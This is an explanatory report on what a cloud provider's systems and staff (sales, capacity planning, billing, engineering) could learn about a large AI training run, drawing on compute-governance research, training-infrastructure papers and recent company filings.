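# Who and what inside a cloud provider would notice a large AI training job

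## How a large training job runs in a cloud data centre

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. For the largest language models, it takes weeks or months and uses tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Because so many chips are expensive to buy and house, many developers rent them from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and rents out the machines in them. The developer, as the provider's customer, writes the training code, holds the data and owns the finished model. The provider signs the contract, supplies the electricity, replaces broken parts and sends the bill. Each of the provider's tasks leaves it with some trace of the job. What anyone could learn from that trace depends on how the job runs and who operates each part of it.

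Meta, which trains on its own machines, has published two of the fullest accounts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the training of a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on up to 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes what changes at six times that scale. The engineering carries over to rented machines, but Meta's training involves no dealings between a cloud provider and a customer. A better guide to those is the *2025 Annual Report* of CoreWeave, an American company that rents GPUs to AI developers.

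### From contract to final checkpoint

CoreWeave's customers generally sign contracts lasting several years, about five on average at the end of 2025, and agree to pay for a set amount of capacity whether or not they use it. Some of these contracts start only when CoreWeave has delivered the machines, so a customer may place an order long before any computing begins. The contract leaves the use of the capacity open, so a customer may train a model on the cluster one month and use the cluster for inference (answering requests with a finished model) the next.

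The provider then has to find servers that sit close together. A server is a single computer, and in Meta's Llama 3 cluster each one held eight GPUs. Two servers filled a rack, 192 racks made a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods in one building made a cluster of about 24,000. Inside a pod every GPU could send data to the others at full speed, but the links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for that. Distance also adds delay. Salpekar and colleagues put the delay between GPUs in different buildings at 30 times the delay within a rack. Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster nevertheless spans several buildings, because one could not hold it. A provider cannot fill such an order with spare machines scattered around its data centres, so somebody has to plan where the job will run.

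New servers need testing before they run jobs. On HyperPod, its managed service for large AI jobs, Amazon's cloud business AWS lets customers turn on a test that holds new servers in a maintenance reservation and stress-tests them and their connections before ordinary jobs can use them.

Next the customer loads its software and data. Llama 3 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or word fragments. At roughly four characters each, they take up about 60 terabytes, a small fraction of the 240 petabytes of storage in the system that served the run. The developer's engineers test the code on a few GPUs before using the whole cluster. According to *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026), the people who write the training software usually also launch the job and monitor it, and they change it only when it pauses or restarts. Some faults appear only at full size, and the engineers may then need the entire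 production cluster for a while to debug them.

A training run repeats a cycle called a step. The software divides the model and the data among the GPUs, each GPU works through its share, the GPUs exchange results, and each updates its part of the model. At Meta's largest scale, a step took about 20 seconds. Engineers call this synchronous training because no GPU can move on until the others have finished. When tens of thousands of GPUs pause together to save their work or wait for data, the data centre's power draw can jump or drop by tens of megawatts at once, which Meta's engineers described as stretching the limits of the power grid.

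The software periodically saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, in a burst that briefly fills the storage network. Large runs need checkpoints because they break down often, and a single failed GPU can halt the whole job. Meta estimates that a run on 100,000 GPUs breaks down about every 18 minutes. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, the system detects the fault, isolates the faulty part, and resumes from the latest checkpoint.

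Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages of a restart. In the simplest method, the software stops the job, returns every GPU to Meta's internal cloud and resubmits the job, which can take five minutes. Standby servers remove most of that delay. The GPUs then re-establish their connections (17 seconds for 16,000 of them, about 200 seconds for 98,000), load the checkpoint and run a slow first training step. The whole recovery took up to ten minutes. Meta's newer method restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the fault while the other groups keep running, which cut the stall to three minutes.

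The first stage may look quite different on rented machines. A customer that rents a whole cluster for years can swap in one of its spare servers without asking the provider, at least until the broken one needs repair.

At the end of Llama 3's training run, Meta trained on longer passages of text, gradually reduced the size of each adjustment to the model, and averaged the last few checkpoints into the finished version. It then ran smaller jobs to teach the model to follow instructions. A customer renting a cluster would still have it at that point, and its monthly bill under a take-or-pay contract would not change.

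### Layers, and who operates them

The bottom layer of an AI data centre is the building, its power supply and its cooling. The network and the servers sit above it, followed by the provider's control software, which assigns machines to customers, tracks the machines' health and records usage for billing. The customer's software is the top layer. It consists of a scheduler, which decides what job runs on which servers, and the training code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper on what providers could do for AI regulation, describes these layers and the main ways of dividing them between the provider and the customer.

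With bare metal, the customer rents whole physical servers and is responsible for all the software on them, while the provider controls the network. With virtual machines, the provider also runs a software layer called the hypervisor on each server, and the customer works in simulated computers on top of it. With a managed training service, the provider also operates the tools that keep the customer's job running.

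| Layer | Bare metal | Virtual machines | Managed training service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Network | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Physical servers | Provider owns and repairs them; customer controls the software | Provider, through the hypervisor | Provider |
| Replacing faulty servers | Provider, often after a request or alarm | Provider, often after a request or alarm | Provider's software, automatically |
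| Job scheduler and restarts | Customer, unless it buys a managed tool | Customer, unless it buys a managed tool | Largely the provider's tools |
| Training code, data, model | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Cloud services don't divide as neatly as the columns suggest. CoreWeave sells bare-metal servers, which have no hypervisor, and uses dedicated networking chips to keep customers separate. It also sells a managed version of Kubernetes, a program that places work across many machines, and a scheduler for research clusters. Its monitoring product, Mission Control, looks for failing servers and can send incidents directly to CoreWeave's experts. The term "bare metal" therefore means that there is no hypervisor, but it is little guide to how closely the provider's staff follow the work.

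Among more managed services, AWS's HyperPod runs health-monitoring software continuously on every cluster, according to *SageMaker HyperPod health-monitoring agent*. AWS's *Automatic node recovery and auto-resume* describes how HyperPod automatically replaces faulty servers and restarts training jobs from the last checkpoint. A customer who turns on auto-resume more or less tells the provider's systems that the job is training.

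*Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (Canini, Benson and colleagues, 2025) emphasises how little information customers and providers share in ordinary rentals. Customers choose their communication software and handle their own failures without knowing the state of the provider's network, while the provider lacks details such as how the customer's GPUs need to communicate. The paper proposes a new interface to close this gap, so its authors have a reason to stress it, but two of them work at Microsoft, a large cloud provider.

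### Whose job it is

This report has so far assumed that the customer is an outside company, so the provider and the customer each know part of what is happening, and a contract and some commercial secrecy limit what they share.

When Google or Meta trains on its own fleet, there is no such boundary. Llama 3 ran under Meta's own scheduler, on Meta's storage and network, and Meta's engineers wrote the tools that diagnosed its failures, so nobody there had to infer that a training run was under way. The Meta papers therefore show which signals exist, but a provider renting out clusters may collect only some of them. The difficulty with in-house training is getting accurate reports. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and developer in one firm have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both gain from fast progress. They have the same concern about close partnerships,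 naming OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, and suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers.

A state that controls the provider could learn whatever the provider's staff know and order them to keep quiet, so the question is whether anyone outside that state would find out. There is little public evidence on this case. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens and companies to help with intelligence work when directed, and the US government's use of surveillance law in 2022 to access more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts. Both are examples of legal compulsion, which falls short of controlling a provider's daily business.

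### Three levels of noticing

"Noticing" a training run can mean three things. Someone at the provider may know that a very large job exists, with one customer keeping thousands of servers busy. Someone may know that the job is training rather than inference or scientific computing, either because the customer said so or because readings from the machines suggest it. Or someone may know that the run has passed a size that a government cares about.

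The best-known such size comes from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication, but the order counted integer operations too. It also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as confirmed in *House Document 119-28* (2025), a White House letter to the Speaker of the House.

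Reaching the 10^26 FLOP threshold in 90 days would take roughly 32,000 H100 GPUs running at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3. That model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, less than two-fifths of the threshold. On 16,384 H100s, each chip delivered about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41% of its peak speed, which comes to about 3.1 × 10^21 operations over 90 days. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching the threshold in the same time would take around 60,000 H100s, assuming the chips reach 34% of peak speed. That looks too high, because scaling Meta's speed down to 34% of peak still gives only about 39,000.

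Until the department set its own criteria, the rule for cloud providers covered a foreign customer's run only if it passed 10^26 operations and also took place on a cluster in one data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The 32,000-GPU run in the example would have passed the size threshold for developers but not met this interim definition, because its cluster had less than a third of the required capacity.

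A provider can have knowledge at one of these levels without having it at the others. If a provider can see that a customer kept 40,000 H100s working hard for 90 days, the total computation must be above 10^26 operations. But as Heim and colleagues point out, the same machines could have been used for one large training run, several smaller ones, or serving a model to users. The total is only an upper limit on the size of any single run. To know that a particular run exceeded 10^26 operations, someone has to know that the work was training and that it was part of a single run.

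At Llama 3's speed per chip, 100,000 GPUs would reach 10^26 operations after about 29 days of uninterrupted work, or 36 days if failures took up a fifth of the time, as they did with Meta's newer recovery method. A provider that only counts operations as they happen would not know that a job was going to pass 10^26 until it did. To know earlier, it would have to look at the size of the cluster and the length of the lease.

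## Three views of how much a provider knows

Researchers disagree about how much a provider already knows about a large training run. Lennart Heim and others who work on AI regulation argue that ordinary business records are enough to reveal one. Engineers at Microsoft and several universities, who want clouds to run more efficiently, complain that providers know very little about their customers' work. Mauricio Baker and other researchers on international AI agreements mostly set the question aside, because they are worried about a provider that helps hide the run.

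### Providers already hold the data

Heim and colleagues note that cloud providers keep records to bill customers, catch fraud, maintain their machines and decide what to sell next. Providers already share some of these records with outsiders, including governments that make a lawful request. Airlines must check passengers' identities on a state's behalf, and banks must keep records that help investigators trace illicit money. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers could play a similar role for AI without reading anyone's code or data. A regulator mostly needs to know what kind of work a customer is doing and how much computation it uses, and providers have most of the records that would show signs of both.

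To check this, they sorted the data into five categories. They drew on conversations with providers and on the privacy policies of AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud, CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and FluidStack.

| Category | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
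| Billing | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server | How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The job itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not arise |

Customers can hardly falsify records such as bills, but these records do not show what the servers did. Readings from inside each server would reveal far more about the job, but only some providers collect them, and a customer could alter the patterns they show.

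Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could use these records to identify a large training job. Very few customers rent tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network, so the provider can rule out nearly all its customers at the start. It checks who the remaining customers are, asks what they want the machines for, and compares their answers with its telemetry, the readings it collects automatically from the machines. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier-scale training run to keep its accelerators busy at a fairly constant rate, send traffic between servers in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet. If the readings left doubt, the provider would investigate further. Heim and colleagues call sorting jobs into kinds "workload classification" and tallying a customer's computation "compute accounting".

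Their best evidence about what providers do comes from six interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. According to the interviews, providers often already collect readings from clusters and servers, and use them to understand customers' work and tune their services. Heim and colleagues also cite published research in which Google, Microsoft and Alibaba analysed such data for business purposes. The interviews are few and now almost three years old, but they do show that the readings reach people with a reason to look at them. However, an engineer who studies a customer's traffic to make the network faster has no particular reason to ask whether the customer is training a frontier model.

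*Governing Through the Cloud* rates record-keeping as highly feasible and the classification of large training and inference jobs as likely feasible. It rates checks on a customer's code or training data as impossible without direct access to them. Heim and colleagues warn that published classifiers were trained mostly on jobs that researchers had run themselves, on a small range of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error means a false report to a regulator. They also expect classification to get harder when a customer tries to disguise its work. They argue that a provider could recognise a large run if it set out to do so, which leaves open whether any provider has.

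#### What the same authors have written since

Three of the eight authors have returned to the subject, and Tim Fist has stayed closest to the original claim. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) looked at customers who split up or disguise a run to stay under a reporting threshold, much as a money launderer breaks a large deposit into small ones. They concluded that providers could probably catch this. They set a modest standard for success, which is that a developer that avoided detection would need at least three years to train its model, by which time the frontier would have moved on.

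Seferis and Fist rely on the 2024 paper for what providers record, so they add no new evidence on that point. Beyond these records, their method requires providers to verify who their customers are and to report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting exists only in part and see the main obstacle as political.

They do write that providers must already verify customers' identities. That looks too strong for the United States. In *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 commentary in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share what they know with the government. She thought providers likely collected some customer information, particularly from the largest customers, but called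 this "informal awareness". Since then, according to CNAS, the US Commerce Department has released an interim rule, dated 16 November 2026, on Chinese companies' remote access to computing. That is a narrower concern than who is training what.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that new training methods need less communication between machines, so developers could spread a run over several clusters or over machines that volunteers contribute. Such runs would be harder to detect, which could weaken the 2024 argument because its method starts with one customer on one very large cluster.

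Heim is also a co-author of Baker's paper, which gives workload classification only a supporting role. This reflects a different problem more than a change in Heim's views, since Baker's paper deals with governments determined to cheat.

In April 2026, a critic from outside the group objected more directly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), classification works in clouds whose customers cooperate, but nobody had systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their workloads. Researchers have since begun to run such tests. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, for example, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried several disguises on a single accelerator, and their detector still recognised most of the training. This weakens the objection, although a customer's cluster is much larger and messier to monitor than one chip.

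### Customers' work is opaque to the provider

The engineers' complaint starts with how little a customer has to tell a cloud provider to rent a computer. The customer picks a type of virtual machine, which fixes the number of processors and the amount of memory. The customer may also add a label, for instance to accept a lower price in return for letting the provider take the machine back at short notice. *Workload Intelligence* (Huang, Parayil and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, Pennsylvania State University and the University of Illinois, reports that the provider's platform typically receives nothing else. The 2024 preprint called customers' work "essentially opaque" to the platform, and the version published in November 2025 called it "largely opaque".

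A provider can save money by moving a job to a cheaper region, pausing it when demand is high, or running it in a building with less backup power. It can do so safely only if it knows what the job will tolerate. To find out, Huang and colleagues surveyed the owners of all 990 workloads that one major cloud provider ran for its own purposes, including web search and office software. They got answers about 188 workloads, which together used 1.4 million processor cores. The researchers had to ask the owners even though these were the provider's own services.

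Without such answers a provider guesses, and Huang and colleagues describe the results as having "questionable accuracy". To be safe, the provider assumes that a virtual machine needs the highest reliability and can't move to another region. Huang and colleagues estimate that an interface for customers to describe their jobs would cut prices by 48.8% on average. That figure is the best indirect argument for their view, because it gives providers a strong commercial reason to get the information from telemetry if they can. Apparently they can't, or can't do it reliably enough to act on.

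This carries over only partly to a large training run. The survey covered ordinary cloud software, while a frontier developer rents dedicated clusters of accelerators, and the missing facts are mostly about service, such as how long an outage a job can survive. A provider might not know whether a customer could cope with an hour's downtime and still be fairly sure that the customer was training a model. Even the virtual machine type reveals more in this setting. If a customer orders 4,000 virtual machines with eight H100s each, the provider can work out from the type and number alone that the cluster has 32,000 GPUs.

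The paper by Canini and colleagues is more relevant because it is about AI jobs. However, the two papers are not independent, since Ricardo Bianchini and Íñigo Goiri of Microsoft co-wrote both.

Canini and colleagues propose an interface, HarmonAIze, that would divide decisions about a job between the provider and the customer. The provider would make the fast decisions within a single training step, such as how to route the results that GPUs exchange, while the customer would make slower ones, such as how many servers to use. Customers would have to share facts they now keep to themselves, which might include how often they want checkpoints and how much each one matters. Today a provider can only infer such things from the outside, and it may have no reason to try.

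The same paper also lists unusual features of AI jobs, which give some support to the opposing view. These jobs run on accelerators, repeat the same cycle, perform predictably and depend on tight synchronisation. Heim and colleagues hope to recognise training by much the same features. A provider can have enough information to identify a training run without the detail it would need to speed it up.

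#### Barriers that providers built on purpose

Some of the opacity is deliberate. Customers worry that a provider's staff might read their data or copy their models, and providers compete to reassure them. AWS has described its safeguards in the most detail. Its servers run on Nitro, a combination of special hardware and a stripped-down hypervisor. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's machine, or see data on its encrypted disks. Staff must maintain servers through a limited set of administrative tools, which AWS logs and audits, and none of which gives access to customer data. According to company statements quoted by AWSInsider (2024), the same restriction applies to servers with GPUs and to those with AWS's own AI chips.

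These are a company's claims about its own product, but they have some outside support. AWS reports that NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would compromise the claims. AWS also writes limits on staff access into its customer agreement and service terms. Heim and colleagues described a general norm in 2024 under which providers do not look at customer data without permission unless they need to keep a cluster healthy or the law compels them. Nitro's design is stricter because engineers cannot look at customer data even to keep a cluster healthy.

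The barrier protects the content of a customer's work, which Heim and colleagues already treat as out of reach. The provider still has its records of the order and the bill, and it can still monitor the building. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider with no privileged access to a server can still measure the server's power draw and its traffic with other servers. The barrier probably matters most for readings from inside the server, such as how busy each accelerator is, because the provider may depend on software that the customer has agreed to run.

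A rule that keeps staff away from customers' machines can make faults harder for the provider to debug. AWS admits that in rare cases its engineers cannot debug a subtle fault in place and have to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce it on separate hardware. As a result, the rule can occasionally put provider staff in contact with the customer's engineers.

Confidential computing uses hardware features to protect code and data while a processor is working on them, when they would ordinarily have to be decrypted. AWS treats protecting the customer from the cloud operator as a central part of the definition. Nvidia built such features into the H100, and Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that providers were increasingly offering them to customers.

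The same features could also let a customer prove something about its job. Two parties encrypt their data and release it only to one agreed program on one particular machine. The hardware runs the program without exposing the data and signs the result. A developer could in principle show its provider, or a regulator, that it had used a certain dataset or run a certain safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated this in production, and that work on proving how much computation a training run had used was at an early stage. In at least one trial, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined. All of this depends on the customer's cooperation, because a developer that wanted to hide a run would use the same features to protect its data without offering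 any proof.

### The provider may be the one hiding the run

In both of these accounts the provider is honest, and the only doubt is how much it can see. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption of honesty in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider rival states that have agreed to limit or control large AI projects and want to check each other's compliance. A government that wanted to cheat could enlist its chip designers, chip manufacturers, cloud providers and AI developers to help. The provider would then know everything about the run and lie about it to inspectors. Several of the security experts interviewed for the paper said this differs from the threats they normally plan for.

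Trusting the operator makes many problems disappear. For example, an accelerator contains counters that record how much work it has done, and an inspector who believed them would not need separate sensors to estimate the same thing. But Baker and colleagues, who give this example, want evidence that would stand up even if the suspect controlled the counters, the logs and the staff who produce them.

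In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the party under inspection first declares its large clusters and what it has used them for. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips, or the work they can do over several months. The inspector must then establish that the declared work took place as described and broke no rules, and that nothing else was running on the declared machines or on hidden ones. They describe six largely separate ways to do this. Three are technical and use security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

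Baker and colleagues give a provider's own view of its customers only a small role. They list workload classification among 15 supplementary methods, because distinguishing development from deployment is too coarse to enforce a rule against particular kinds of either. The method in Heim and colleagues' 2024 paper begins by picking out the handful of customers with enormous clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) poses a sharper challenge to this method, because it recommends assuming that all of a cloud's customers may be acting for one party. If a state has spread the work among dozens of apparent customers, no single one stands out.

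The weakness of this approach is that little of it exists yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Network taps that captured all traffic would require new versions of the hardware around the chips, and strict checks might need a sensor or tap for every accelerator, or millions of devices in all. Personnel-based methods could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team. Some of the research has reached the experimental stage. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for training in the electricity use of a whole facility, so an inspector would need a meter but no help from the operator. So far they have tested the method only on simulated data-centre power.

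When Baker and colleagues discuss how to tell whether a provider or its customer is to blame for a violation, they suppose that an honest provider could reasonably be expected to detect it sooner than an international inspector, and to report it. A provider that stayed silent might then be complicit. This inference depends on how much providers see. If Huang and colleagues are right that a provider's systems receive little more than a machine type, an honest company could miss a violation and look guilty. So although Baker and colleagues set out not to rely on the provider's word, they still need to know how much a provider can see, which the others disagree about.

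### Which question each view answers

Much of the disagreement arises because the writers have different people in mind. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes a customer who hides training from the provider from a hardware operator who hides it from a regulator. The operator is harder to catch because it controls all the software. Heim and colleagues write mainly about the customer who hides, and Baker and colleagues about the operator. The engineers describe ordinary customers, who aren't trying to hide their training and don't mention it because nobody asked.

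The three levels of noticing make the overlap clearer.

| What someone would have to notice | Heim and colleagues | Huang and colleagues; Canini and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large job exists | The provider knows from its bills | The provider knows the type and number of machines | An honest provider would know; an inspector needs separate evidence |
| The job is training | The provider can probably work it out | The customer does not have to say, and inference is unreliable | Classification helps an inspector but cannot settle the matter |
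| The run has passed a legal size | The provider can set an upper limit, and do better if it can classify the job | Outside their subject | An inspector compares the developer's declaration with physical measurements |

Nobody disputes that a provider knows when one customer rents an enormous cluster. The disagreement is over whether the provider can tell that the job is training, and it is smaller than the papers' wording suggests. Heim and colleagues mean that the provider holds data from which it could work this out, while Huang and colleagues mean that the customer does not tell the platform. Both can be true of the same provider, which may hold telemetry that nobody has ever searched for signs of training.

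The "platform" that Huang and colleagues write about is software that automatically places virtual machines for very large numbers of customers, who may never speak to anyone at the company. A developer that wants 30,000 linked GPUs for several years has to negotiate with staff, who will probably ask when it needs the GPUs, how they should be connected and perhaps what they are for. What the staff learn may never enter the systems studied by Huang and colleagues. Their evidence therefore reveals little about the sales and planning staff, and the six interviews of 2023 and 2024 are mostly informative about telemetry.

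Neither group of cloud researchers claims that a provider's records alone are enough to apply legal thresholds. Someone still has to connect the computation to a particular model, and the developer is best placed to do that.

### Where the views part

The size of an order is the simplest sign of a large training job, and the 2024 argument relies on it most. Heim and colleagues think a customer who orders tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be doing large-scale training, though they accept that the same machines could serve a finished model instead. Baker and colleagues add a test that needs no telemetry, which is to ask whether the customer's story makes sense. For example, an AI company that claimed to be spending $1 billion on weather simulation would look suspicious. But this test works only if the customer's name and business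 are genuine and the people who handle the order think about what it is for.

The engineers have watched providers infer customers' needs from telemetry and get them wrong often enough that providers have to be cautious. Heim and colleagues can reply that training is easier to recognise, because a synchronised job on thousands of accelerators behaves very differently from office software. Which side is right depends on which readings a provider gets from machines that it has barred its own staff from entering, and on how well a classifier works on a customer who doesn't want to be recognised.

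When hardware fails, it draws in people who would otherwise never think about the customer's job. How much they learn is disputed. Canini and colleagues describe the customer restarting its own run while the provider deals with the broken server, with neither knowing much about the other's half of the problem. AWS describes engineers from both sides working together on subtle faults. Baker and colleagues see the staff who maintain a data centre as potential witnesses, regardless of what the provider's management wants them to say.

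The views differ most on reporting, because a provider could know everything about a job and it might make no difference if the provider told no one. Seferis and Fist need providers to pass on what they know about large jobs, while Baker and colleagues would treat a failure to do so as evidence against the provider. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes a case in which Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips remotely through AWS, although American export rules barred Chinese buyers from purchasing such chips directly. Reuters journalists discovered this in Chinese procurement documents, and the commentary leaves open whether anyone at AWS had already noticed.

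## What sales, capacity and billing staff see

An order for tens of thousands of accelerators usually reaches a provider's commercial staff months before the customer can use them. If size alone were enough to identify a training run, they would be the first to know. A salesperson takes the order, credit and contract staff check the customer's finances and draw up the terms, solution engineers design the cluster, capacity planners find the chips, power and floor space, and billing staff send the invoices.

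### Sales and contracts

Small customers can rent GPUs without dealing with most of these staff. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* describes a service through which customers reserve GPU servers online, up to eight weeks ahead. One reservation covers at most 64 servers, and one organisation can hold at most 256 on any date, or 2,048 H100s. By June 2026, a reservation could last six months (AWS, 2026). Running all 2,048 chips for that long at 40% of their peak speed would complete about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the 10^26 at which the 2023 executive order required developers to report. Newer chips narrow the gap, but a frontier developer would need far more computing power than this service offers.

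Anything much larger goes through a person. Heim and Egan (2023) told the US Commerce Department in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that customers who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate, because the chips were scarce. AWS's online limit is now four times that number. A cluster of 32,000 GPUs, enough to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, would be about sixteen times that limit.

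The account manager knows who the customer is, which chips it wants, how many, and from what date. The customer may also have explained what they are for. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, from the rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic and xAI, the AI company that SpaceX had acquired, both said Anthropic planned to use the machines to improve service for subscribers to two paid Claude plans. Anthropic added that it both trains and runs Claude on Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips. An account manager therefore can't tell from the type of chip what the customer will use it for, and can't easily check the customer's explanation either. Heim and Egan warned that providers can collect such statements but would struggle to verify them, partly because they promise customers so much privacy.

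Contract staff know the price, the dates and the exit terms. Willison (2026) posted the relevant passage from SpaceX's S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, for capacity at Colossus 1 and a newer site, Colossus 2. Either company can leave with 90 days' notice. The fees over the full term come to nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX disclosed these terms to investors, so nobody needed a source inside the company to learn that Anthropic had rented an enormous amount of computing.

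Credit staff want to know whether a customer can keep paying for years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic has committed to multi-billion-dollar cloud contracts while its own customers can leave at any time. If demand for Claude slowed, those contracts would squeeze Anthropic's margins. A provider that depends on such a customer has good reason to study how well the customer's products sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. A credit analyst could tell from those two figures that Anthropic needs a lot of capacity for inference, but not how it divides its machines between inference and training.

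Anthropic's longer-term plans are bigger still. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from Anthropic's S-1, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the compute commitments in the same filing at roughly $800 billion. The two figures may cover different things. A single training run costs a tiny fraction of either total.

### Designing and housing the cluster

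Solution engineers probably learn more about the job than anyone in sales, because a customer that wants a large cluster has to specify how to connect the chips. Heim and Egan explain that training needs fast links among all the chips, whereas a company serving a finished model runs many separate copies of it. Each copy needs fast links only within its own small group of chips, and the company can spread the copies over several data centres. If a customer asks for one fast network joining 30,000 GPUs, the engineer can reasonably suspect training.

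It is less certain how often such conversations happen. Heim and Egan called the process "somewhat opaque" and only presumed that customers negotiate with sales engineers, though they wrote that providers often build clusters around one customer's needs.

The network is a weaker clue when the customer rents a ready-made cluster. AWS automatically places the servers in a Capacity Block close together on its fastest networks, and it recommends the service for surges in inference as well as for training. A customer that only wants to answer more requests therefore gets a network fit for training without asking for one. xAI likewise advertises Colossus for training, inference and scientific simulation. The engineers' design documents show what the cluster could do and perhaps what the customer first intended, but not what it runs later.

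Capacity planners, who often work in megawatts, have to think further ahead because a provider may need years to arrange power and buildings. In May 2026 Anthropic listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of the year, and another with Google and Broadcom for 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Colossus 1 has a little over 300 megawatts for its 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate a gigawatt would power about 730,000 GPUs, although Amazon's and Google's own chips will draw different amounts. A planner with such an order can tell long in advance that the customer will have enough computing capacity for training runs far above 10^26 operations.

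The provider can also work out which of its clusters could handle such a run. Heim and colleagues expected the list to be short, because each provider tends to specialise in a few combinations of chips and servers.

The location of the machines may be another clue. Anthropic's deal with Amazon includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe, and Anthropic said that customers in fields such as finance and health care increasingly need computing in their own region to comply with local rules. A developer has no such reason to spread a training run across continents.

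Planners see much less of what happens inside a reservation. AWS's *Amazon EC2 capacity blocks for ML can be shared across multiple accounts* (2026) describes a change that lets an organisation buy one block of capacity and have several of its accounts run different workloads on it. AWS presents this as a way to keep expensive chips busy. The planner sees a single reservation in constant use, though one team may be using it to train a small model and another to serve customers.

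Each planner also sees only one provider's share. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and has a $50 billion infrastructure project with Fluidstack, so no provider can work out Anthropic's total use from its own records. Forlini reported that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, which may soon move some of that use off rented machines. No outside company would have a sales or planning file on a job run there.

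### From chip-hours to FLOP

Billing staff hold the records that come closest to what regulators count. Providers charge for accelerators by the chip-hour, which is one chip rented for one hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that a provider can convert chip-hours into a number of operations. This is compute accounting, and it needs only one multiplication:

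total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most floating-point operations (FLOP) a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the average share of that peak the job achieves. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It reaches 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and uses 69 million chip-hours.

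The price depends on where the customer rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals from specialist GPU clouds stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a US price of $5.19 before a change scheduled for that month. At these prices, the run would cost about $190 million, $245 million and $360 million respectively. Heim and Egan estimated in 2023 that a run of this size would cost at least $350 million, at $5 an hour.

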